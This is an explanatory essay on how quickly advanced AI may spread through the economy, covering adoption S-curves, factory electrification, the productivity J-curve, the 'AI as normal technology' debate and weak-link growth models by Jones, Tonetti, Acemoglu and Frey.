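# How fast advanced AI will spread through the economy, and how regulation, skilled labour, materials and energy limit it

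## What it means for a technology to spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy until it changes how work is done. It usually takes much longer than the invention itself. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first commercial sale of electric power to 1882, yet electric motors did not replace steam engines as the main source of power in American factories until about 1920. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how long diffusion will take for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for systems more capable than today's. Some expect a few years, others several decades. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use "adoption" for several things that happen at different times.

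### Capability, deployment, breadth and depth

If a language model (an AI system trained on text) can draft a commercial contract about as well as a junior lawyer, it has a capability. A test can demonstrate that capability before anyone's work has changed. The capability is deployed when a software company builds the model into a legal product that people can use, with templates, access controls and a price.

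Next, the legal department of a manufacturing firm buys the product. The firm would now answer yes to a survey asking if it uses AI, whether its lawyers open the tool once a month or for every contract. The breadth of adoption is the share of firms or people who answer yes.

Depth of adoption is how much of the work the AI does. In the legal department, it stays low as long as the lawyers work as before and consult the tool only now and then. It rises when sales staff produce the standard contracts themselves, the lawyers read only the unusual ones, and management rewrites the rules on who may approve what. This reorganisation takes far more time than signing up for the product, and most of the economic effect depends on it.

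Breadth and depth of use can grow at different rates. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reports that the number of ChatGPT users grew about 4.5-fold between January 2024 and April 2025, while the number of paying users, who have fuller access to the best models, grew only about 3.3-fold.

### The S-curve

Adoption plotted against time usually looks like a stretched S. It starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

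A(t) = C / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of firms, households or tasks that the technology has reached by time t. Adoption levels off at the ceiling C, which can be well below 100% because some firms hardly ever need a contract. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest, and k sets the speed of adoption.

The S-curve comes from a simple assumption about growth, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C), where A is the current level of adoption and C is its ceiling. Adoption grows in proportion to A, because people copy what they see working, and to the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. At first nearly all of it is unfilled, so adoption grows almost exponentially at rate k. Growth slows later because few potential adopters remain.

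The value of k determines how many years A takes to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. When A is 10% of the ceiling, exp(−k(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 / k years before the midpoint. The curve is symmetrical, so A reaches 90% of the ceiling ln 9 / k years after the midpoint. The whole climb therefore takes 2 ln 9 / k years, or about 4.39/k. That is 10 years when k = 0.44 and about 29 years when k = 0.15.

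A few years of early data can give a fair estimate of the growth rate k but almost no information about the ceiling C. While adoption is far below the ceiling, the curve is nearly identical to C·exp(k(t − t0)), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint t0 produces the same early numbers. Even with later data, the result depends on what one counts. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the share of American businesses that pay for AI products, using corporate-card data to mid-2025, and got roughly 80% by 2028. It called the fit naive and suspected that the card company's customers were early adopters. Even if the projection holds, it covers only how many businesses pay for AI, not how much they use it.

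The same curve can describe depth when applied to tasks. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, multiplies the share of all tasks that AI is technically able to do by the share of those tasks that firms have actually automated, which follows a logistic curve. If AI can eventually do 60% of tasks and firms eventually automate 80% of those, the long-run result is 48% of all tasks. Chen chose these values for a stress test of the financial system, not as measurements or forecasts. The multiplication still shows that a leap in capability has little immediate effect while firms have automated only a small share of the tasks AI can do.

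### How electric motors spread through factories

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if most industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the textbook case. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", given that published lists of such technologies run from the waterwheel to lasers. They still apply it to electricity, whose effects they find in nearly every branch of manufacturing.

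David (1990) pointed out how slowly electricity had spread. In 1899, about two decades after the first practical lamps, electric light had reached 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting a remark the economist Robert Solow made about computers in 1987.

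The reason lies largely in how a steam-powered factory worked. In Devine's description, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Belts passed between floors through holes that also let fire spread. The whole network turned all day however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the whole factory.

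Owners of the first electric factories kept all of this and replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement beside the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts. Devine notes that nobody at the time thought this odd. The shafts were already there, manufacturers knew their faults, and installing a motor meant changing only the power source.

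Engineers then moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, and later to "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine. Unit drive brought the large gains, most of which had little to do with the energy bill. David and Wright explain that without overhead shafting, a factory could be a light single-storey building. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through without doubling back, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest. But this required a new factory, and replacing the old one did not pay while it was still serviceable.

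The spread of electric motors in factories fits the logistic curve well. They supplied about 5% of factory power in 1899 and just over 50% in 1919. A curve through 5% and 50% in those years, with a ceiling of 100%, has a k of about 0.15 and predicts 81% for 1929. The actual figure in Devine's data was 78%.

Productivity growth lagged behind the spread of motors. Economists measure it here as total factor productivity (TFP), the output a sector gets from a given quantity of capital and labour. In American manufacturing, TFP grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919, the decade in which motors became the main source of power, and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. Output per unit of capital had been falling since 1879 and began to rise only after 1919. In the terms used above, motors first spread in breadth, and the gains came with depth, when firms built plants around them.

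The surge had other causes besides rebuilding. David and Wright write that the price of purchased power fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, as regional utilities with large power stations replaced small local generators. Mass immigration from Europe ended in the same years, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher in real terms than a decade before. Employers had reason to use less labour and keep reliable workers, and a growing supply of high-school graduates could learn new routines quickly. In their account, several largely independent developments came together in the 1920s, so it is hard to say how long electrification alone would have taken to yield its benefits.

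Other countries electrified at different speeds. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan's factories, relying on borrowed technology, were more electrified than American ones by 1930. Later adopters could avoid the pioneer's mistakes, but they did not all benefit equally. British manufacturing TFP grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate in the 1920s.

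### The productivity J-curve

Slow rebuilding delays the gains from a new technology, and official statistics may misreport those gains while the rebuilding is under way. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) starts from the complementary investment that a general-purpose technology needs in new procedures, training, adapted software and managers' experience. Much of this investment is intangible, and national accounts record it poorly or not at all.

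Suppose the legal department from the earlier example has ten lawyers who complete 1,000 contracts a year. For one year, two of them stop drafting to rewrite the templates, test the AI tool against old contracts and work out who should check what. The department still pays ten salaries but completes only 800 contracts, so its measured productivity falls by 20%. The two lawyers have produced something valuable, but it isn't counted as output. The next year, all ten work on contracts and complete 1,300. Measured productivity rises by more than 60%, which overstates the improvement because some of the extra output is the return on an asset that the department paid for earlier but never recorded in its books.

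The general argument uses the standard equation for productivity growth:

g_A = g_Y − s_K·g_K − s_N·g_N

TFP growth (g_A) is output growth (g_Y) minus the growth of capital (g_K) and labour (g_N), each weighted by its share of income (s_K or s_N). Measured TFP growth is too low while firms are building intangible assets, because measured output leaves out those assets. Once the assets are in use, measured growth is too high because they are also missing from measured capital. Plotted over time, the error falls and then rises in a J shape. It disappears in the long run, when intangible investment and the stock of intangible assets grow at the same rate, even though firms keep investing.

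Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate intangible assets that no accounts record, such as the training that goes with new computers. When investors value a company at more than its visible assets would cost to replace, part of the excess can reflect these intangible assets. Counting them put American TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which means the official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year in between. The estimate depends on share prices, so an overvalued market would make the intangible assets look larger than they are. For AI itself, the researchers found "small but growing" effects, using data that end well before the present generation of language models.

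### Why these patterns do not settle the case of AI

Two technologies can both follow an S-curve, yet one can take decades longer to spread than the other. Epoch AI found that household technologies introduced around 1900 took about 40 years to reach 70% of American homes, while those introduced around 2000 took about 17. The comparison leaves out technologies that never reached 70%, and a household buying a microwave oven has much less to reorganise than a firm adopting AI. The ceiling of AI's curve also rises whenever a new model can do tasks that the last one could not, so a curve fitted to today's products may level off too early.

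Electrification is only one case, and its main delay came from durable buildings and machines. AI reaches most offices through computers and networks that are already there. Epoch AI found that developers who pay to use models from the AI company Anthropic switched almost entirely to each new version within two months. This is fast, but it is more like replacing a factory's motor than rebuilding the factory, because the work around the model can stay the same. Those who expect AI to take decades to spread think an office's procedures and division of labour will be about as hard to replace as a factory's line shafts were.

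Another weakness of the J-curve is that it doesn't predict how long the wait for productivity gains will last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the idea both to electrification, where the wait lasted a generation, and to the British industrial revolution, where it lasted half a century. Weak productivity figures also can't confirm in the early years that a J-curve is under way. Heavy spending on AI with little measured gain could mean that firms are building hidden assets or, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, that the technology is a disappointment. How long the dip lasts depends on how quickly firms can build the complements. With electricity, people had to do all of that work, including redesigning factories around the motor. An AI system might be able to do part of the redesign, but the history of electrification offers no evidence about how much time that would save.

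## The view that advanced AI will spread over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case for slow diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects will depend on how people and institutions take it up. Those effects could still be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They restated the argument in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

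### Four stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages: new methods, products, early use, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used programming as an example. Language models are the method, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and early use is individuals creating simple apps with it. For the adaptation stage he lists "extreme personalization", which presumably means software made to order for each user.

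Progress in AI methods depends on computing power, money and the habits of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the field sidelined neural networks for decades, and they suspect that researchers now concentrate too narrowly on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor say the case for slow diffusion applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

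To turn a method into a product, developers must make it reliable outside the laboratory. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and the data improved the software. This took over two decades, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Office work is less dangerous, but much of a firm's knowledge of its own procedures is unwritten, and privacy concerns prevent developers from using other data. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning in each sector and, for complex tasks, in each organisation.

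In the third stage, users have to change their habits and find out what the product is good for. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The figures are now more than two years old, but they show that a technology can reach many people well before they use it much.

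In the case of electricity, adaptation was the stage at which factory owners rebuilt their plants around the electric motor. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call adaptation much more uncertain than the change in users' habits, because it often requires people to act together or to change institutions that resist reform. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

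### Why they expect slow effects even from much better models

An invented example shows how the stages limit the gain from faster research. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, a product one year, early use three years and reorganisation fourteen, for a total of 20 years. If AI research became ten times faster, the first stage would shrink to about ten weeks, but the whole process would still take more than 18 years. The real stages overlap and feed back into each other, so the argument assumes that faster progress in methods would leave the later stages about as long as before.

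Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to think advanced AI will spread over decades. AI often speeds up steps that were not causing delays, because earlier technology had already made them efficient. The steps that do cause delays tend to involve regulation or other outside constraints. In law and scientific research, competition can also cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can prepare twice as many documents, each has more to read and neither is better off.

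They also doubt that a large part of the economy could become automatable all at once. In the essay, they argue that once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, including tasks that don't exist today. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. If they are right, a machine that could do every task people were paid for in 2025 might still leave plenty of paid work in 2045.

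### Why consequential tasks come last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work with other researchers, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In most cases, the organisations using the software still relied on simple, decades-old statistical models. Modern machine learning was rare, and they found no transformers.

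Their main explanation is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. The tool had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat it, and that information isn't available when a warning would be useful.

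Regulators often enforce caution in such fields, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the market does too. They compare the self-driving car companies Waymo and Cruise. Waymo expanded conservatively and had the better safety record, while Cruise expanded aggressively and fell behind, largely because it lost its licence. From cases like these, they predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

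### "Deployment is not diffusion"

A company can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of users almost as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this deployment from diffusion, which they say depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. Their example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

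They report that use of thinking models later rose dramatically, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chooses the model automatically. They take this as proof that product work matters. But it is also awkward for their view, because what looks like a barrier of human habit can be a flaw in the product that a software update can fix.

They most sharply criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than earlier services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until enough other people had joined. Spotify at first admitted users by invitation only. Netflix charged a subscription and started with a small catalogue. Threads, a social media app that its owner promoted through Instagram, at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT but then proved "something of a dud". Their main objection is that two months is too short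 for anyone to reorganise their work.

These objections show that the chart is not evidence of how deeply people have adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they add that growth soon slowed because ChatGPT grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year. Epoch AI's user count, mentioned earlier, shows that growth sped up again from the start of 2024.

They concede that instant deployment "probably made diffusion slightly faster", but think it mainly makes adoption feel faster. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and websites multiplied. AI users have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide not to.

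### Diffusion and the rise of nations

Narayanan and Kapoor name the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as an influence. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gained lasting economic advantage by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries. He rejects the common explanation that they rose by inventing the technology or dominating the most spectacular new industry. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanised production more widely, helped by a broad supply of trained mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in important branches of electronics, but American firms used computers across more of the economy.

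Ding's cases support the claim that diffusion matters more than invention. They are weaker evidence that AI will take decades to spread, because he compares countries and explains why some were faster. If training more engineers speeds up diffusion, as he argues, the length of the delay depends partly on policy.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass human abilities. He answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks they study the most cautious adopters, but the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training sessions before it could use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used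 it for clinical decisions. He argues that language models fit into existing work with almost no integration because people can consult them much as they would a junior colleague.

Most of his figures measure breadth, so the objection about deployment and diffusion applies to them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, often for mundane jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is so far below 76% that the two surveys almost certainly measured different habits.

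Alexander argues more convincingly that time spent using AI is a poor measure of its importance, since an official could settle a tariff policy with a chatbot in one sitting. He thinks the most important adopters are governments, the military and the AI companies themselves, which have plenty of skill and few rules to slow them. If he is right, AI could have enormous effects while most firms had barely changed. But his claim is largely about power and research, and he accepts that factories face more barriers because they need robots and new equipment.

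He also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive within months, so he attributes the cars' two decades of development to the amount of data that current AI needs, which better systems might reduce. Needing less data would shorten product development, but it would not by itself persuade a regulator or an insurer that the product was safe.

Alexander thinks the central issue is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. He expects this loop to begin within two to ten years and to make present limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he misunderstands what they disagree about. They don't expect this loop to produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, and improving its design doesn't remove them. Their complaint is fair for parts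 of his reply, such as his discussion of human evolution, which addresses a biological view of intelligence that they reject. But he did engage with their argument about diffusion, and they responded with a few examples and promised a full analysis later.

### What would refute the thesis

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the claim that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that the long causal chain between a capability and its effects gives society many chances to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim" and grant that many readers find it almost tautological. They add that people shouldn't become more inclined to agree with them when a model disappoints, or less inclined after a breakthrough.

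Put this way, the thesis excludes very little. The chain's four stages could take five years or fifty. The word "normal" is also broad. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few decades, and objects that nobody would call that normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that advanced AI will take decades to spread is a separate and riskier claim, which they derive mostly from history and which could prove wrong. In November 2025 they and several colleagues, including three who co-wrote AI 2027, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The paper defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that do virtually everything people can do, faster and more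 cheaply. They all agree that if developers build and deploy such systems within a decade, the normal technology view has failed or is no longer useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI.

This is a valid test, but its result would come late. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment, and that developers can reach it only through long feedback from the real world. A model that passed every laboratory test but was little used by firms would not contradict their view. High benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test problems) won't settle the disagreement either, since both groups thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

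They also disagreed little about the near future. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, one of the AI 2027 authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both sides expected AI to keep spreading fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives, and expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025. At the time, the AI 2027 authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

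How deeply organisations use AI would be better early evidence. If hospitals, courts or banks let AI make consequential decisions within two or three years of a new capability, and reorganised their work around it, that would seriously weaken the prediction about high-consequence tasks, long before anyone agreed that strong AGI existed.

### Whether they have changed their view

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor promised a full analysis of how fast AI will spread. *At a glance*, the list of their most important essays up to August 2026, does not include it. Their 2026 publications apply their framework to particular fields, such as legal services and software engineering.

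In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson tested the economic half of Kapoor and Narayanan's case in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They report that he agreed with them about jobs because economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are consistent with AI spreading over decades, but also with the early years of a much faster spread, when the S-curve of adoption is still nearly flat.

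Thompson was far more worried about misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in reply that slow diffusion delays effects on employment but does not protect against attackers, who can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. In the same month, they and three colleagues wrote about an operating system that Google said its AI agents had built, and accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

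They have also become more careful about self-improvement. In April 2025 they said their argument held however fast methods advanced. That September they admitted in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 the condition was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He also said he was "not losing sleep" over it.

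Narayanan and Kapoor still expect slow economic change, as they did in 2025, but now on the condition that AI doesn't begin to improve itself in a sudden leap. In the abstract of his May 2026 Stanford seminar, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, Narayanan calls it "worth taking seriously" that AI will automate most cognitive labour. He and Kapoor had already accepted that possibility for the long run in the joint statement.

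## The view that the slowest tasks set the pace of growth

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects because organisations take a long time to change. Many economists also expect gradual effects, but because producing almost anything takes many tasks, and the tasks AI can't do limit total output, however cheap the others become. For example, if AI produces a building's drawings for free, the architect still has to wait for someone to pour the concrete. This limit would apply even if every firm adopted AI overnight.

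### Baumol's cost disease

The argument goes back to the economist William Baumol, who studied the finances of the performing arts in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in the 19th century. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages have risen with their output. To keep musicians from leaving for other work, concert halls have to raise pay too, so tickets cost more even though the performance is the same. Economists call this the cost disease, and they also find it in teaching and nursing.

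The same mechanism limits growth. Imagine a society of 100 workers that always wants one unit of care with each unit of goods. Each worker can produce one unit of either, so 50 make goods and 50 provide care. If machines make the goods workers ten times as productive, about 41 of them can move into care, and output rises to about 91 units of each, a gain of 82%. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%, because nearly everyone already works in care. Advances in making goods alone can't raise output above 100 units of each.

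Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to AI. They suggested that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Their model treats AI as a further stage of automation, in which machines take over workers' tasks one by one. As long as some tasks are left to people, those tasks can hold growth down. But growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and new ideas.

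### Tasks as links in a chain

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since worked out the argument in more detail with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. They call a task that other tasks can't replace a "weak link". The idea draws partly on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal had gone brittle in the cold, regardless of the quality of its other parts.

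Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for combining tasks:

Y = (Σ a_i · Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i done, and a_i is its weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as the amount of one task grows towards infinity, its term in the sum shrinks to zero and the terms for the other tasks keep output finite. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited.

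Jones and Tonetti treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within a task. A computer can completely replace a typist, for example. But more typing can't make up for having nobody to decide what the letter should say, because that is a different task.

### A worked example

With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1. If all tasks have equal weight, total output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/Y_i. For example, if there are ten tasks with one worker each, and each worker produces one unit, the average of 1/Y_i is 1, so total output is 1.

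Suppose AI does five of the tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, so 1/Y_i falls to zero for those five. If the five displaced workers stay in their old tasks, they add nothing, and the other five tasks produce as much as before. The average of 1/Y_i is then 0.5, and total output doubles. If the displaced workers move to the other five tasks, each of those tasks has two workers and produces two units. The average is then 0.25, and total output is four times its original level.

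If AI does nine of the ten tasks and workers stay where they are, output rises tenfold. If the workers all move to the last task, that task produces ten units, the average of 1/Y_i is 0.01, and output rises 100-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to have had the second case in mind in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10% (quoted in Gans, *The Last Ten Per Cent*).

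If AI makes a share s of tasks free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay in those tasks and (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) if they move to the remaining ones. The table applies both formulas and shows the yearly growth each gain would mean if it took 20 years. It also gives the results for σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

| Tasks AI makes free | Displaced workers | Output, σ = 0.5 | Yearly growth | Output, σ = 0.3 | Yearly growth |
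|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | stay | 2 times | 3.5% | 1.3 times | 1.5% |
| 50% | move | 4 times | 7.2% | 2.7 times | 5.1% |
| 90% | stay | 10 times | 12.2% | 2.7 times | 5.1% |
| 90% | move | 100 times | 25.9% | 27 times | 17.9% |

Automation can therefore have large effects even with weak links. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the growth in the table would be in addition to growth from other progress. Automating half of all tasks over 20 years, with σ = 0.5 and workers who move, would more than quadruple the usual rate.

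But most of the gain comes late. Suppose AI takes over tasks at a steady pace and has taken over 90% of them after 20 years. With σ = 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, output grows 3.3-fold in the first ten years and about a further 30-fold in the next ten. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also concludes from his own model that growth accelerates greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

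The example assumes that displaced workers do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them. It also ignores the tools and buildings they would need, which models with capital accumulation include. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so an economy that automates quickly might spend years closer to the "stay" rows than the "move" rows.

### How weak the links are

Economists can't observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of these studies finds an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, such estimates are an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

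Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of national income should have risen sharply. In American private business, its share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that firms spend a smaller share of income on it while using far more of it, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

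With σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%, software's current share of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where AI does all cognitive work for free. They assume this work accounts for a third of GDP, and with σ = 0.3 GDP would rise by a little under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a similar example from the essay, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The 19% gain implies σ = 0.2 and is far below the doubling in the worked example.

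These calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle. If all the office workers in the second illustration moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as anyone, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. The most widely quoted small numbers thus depend on two pessimistic assumptions, a low σ and no movement of labour. Jones and Tonetti present these calculations as preliminary exercises before a fuller model.

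In the fuller model, automation speeds up research, and research produces better machines, which take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run two versions of it. If machines keep improving at the typical pace of American business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives newer results for the fast version, in which growth climbs to 13%.

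The fast version is a thought experiment that begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow version twice, once with all tasks eventually automatable and once with 3% of tasks permanently reserved for people. In the distant future, growth explodes in the first case and dwindles in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so data from that period could not settle which is right.

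Both versions depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and it estimated 33% for private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From this they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the tool's rate of automation is twice the true rate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. They label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

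### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. For small changes, the gain in TFP is roughly the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving there, so his method doesn't need a value for σ.

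Acemoglu used an earlier estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. This leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, suggested an average saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up only part of the cost of a task, so the saving in total cost is about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a gain of roughly 0.66% over the whole decade.

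Each of these inputs could be too low. If firms automated all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them, the result would be more than four times as high. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 points a year. The experiments also tested early language models, and the calculation leaves out any effect of AI on research. The estimate is best read as the effect of adopting 2023's technology slowly, not as a limit on what better systems could do.

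### Checking as the weak link

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that the need to check AI's output is a weak link that earlier computers largely avoided. Spreadsheets and search engines helped people calculate and find information faster. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong input, but it didn't make up its calculations. AI produces the finished text or program, and its mistakes can look as plausible as its correct answers. Someone accountable for the result has to check it, which takes much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

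Frey calls this a "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. A lawyer who needs ten hours to write a brief, and four to check one drafted by AI, can produce two and a half times as many briefs in the same time by using AI. If checking takes eleven hours, the tool slows the lawyer down.

He supports this with two studies. In customer support, where the questions are standard and a bad answer is easy to spot, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. Experienced software developers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because of the time they spent writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing and correcting the output. That trial used tools from early 2025, so its result may not hold for current ones. The difference between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check should outlast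 both figures. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing that contained citations made up by AI. The opposing lawyers caught them before the firm did.

Frey concludes from this that AI will probably not match the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when American output per hour grew by about 3% a year. His argument shows why producing drafts faster is not enough, but it supports that forecast only if checking stays slow. Frey himself wants firms to build records of where claims come from and what an AI system did, which would make checking easier. He expects courts, insurers and regulators to take longer over this than AI companies take to produce new models.

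### Self-improving technology and adoption

The weak-link argument reached financial markets in February 2026. The investment research firm Citrini Research and co-author Alap Shah had published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI had pushed unemployment to 10.2% and American share prices had fallen by 38%. The trading firm Citadel Securities responded with a note that Fortune (2026) attributes to its strategist Frank Flight.

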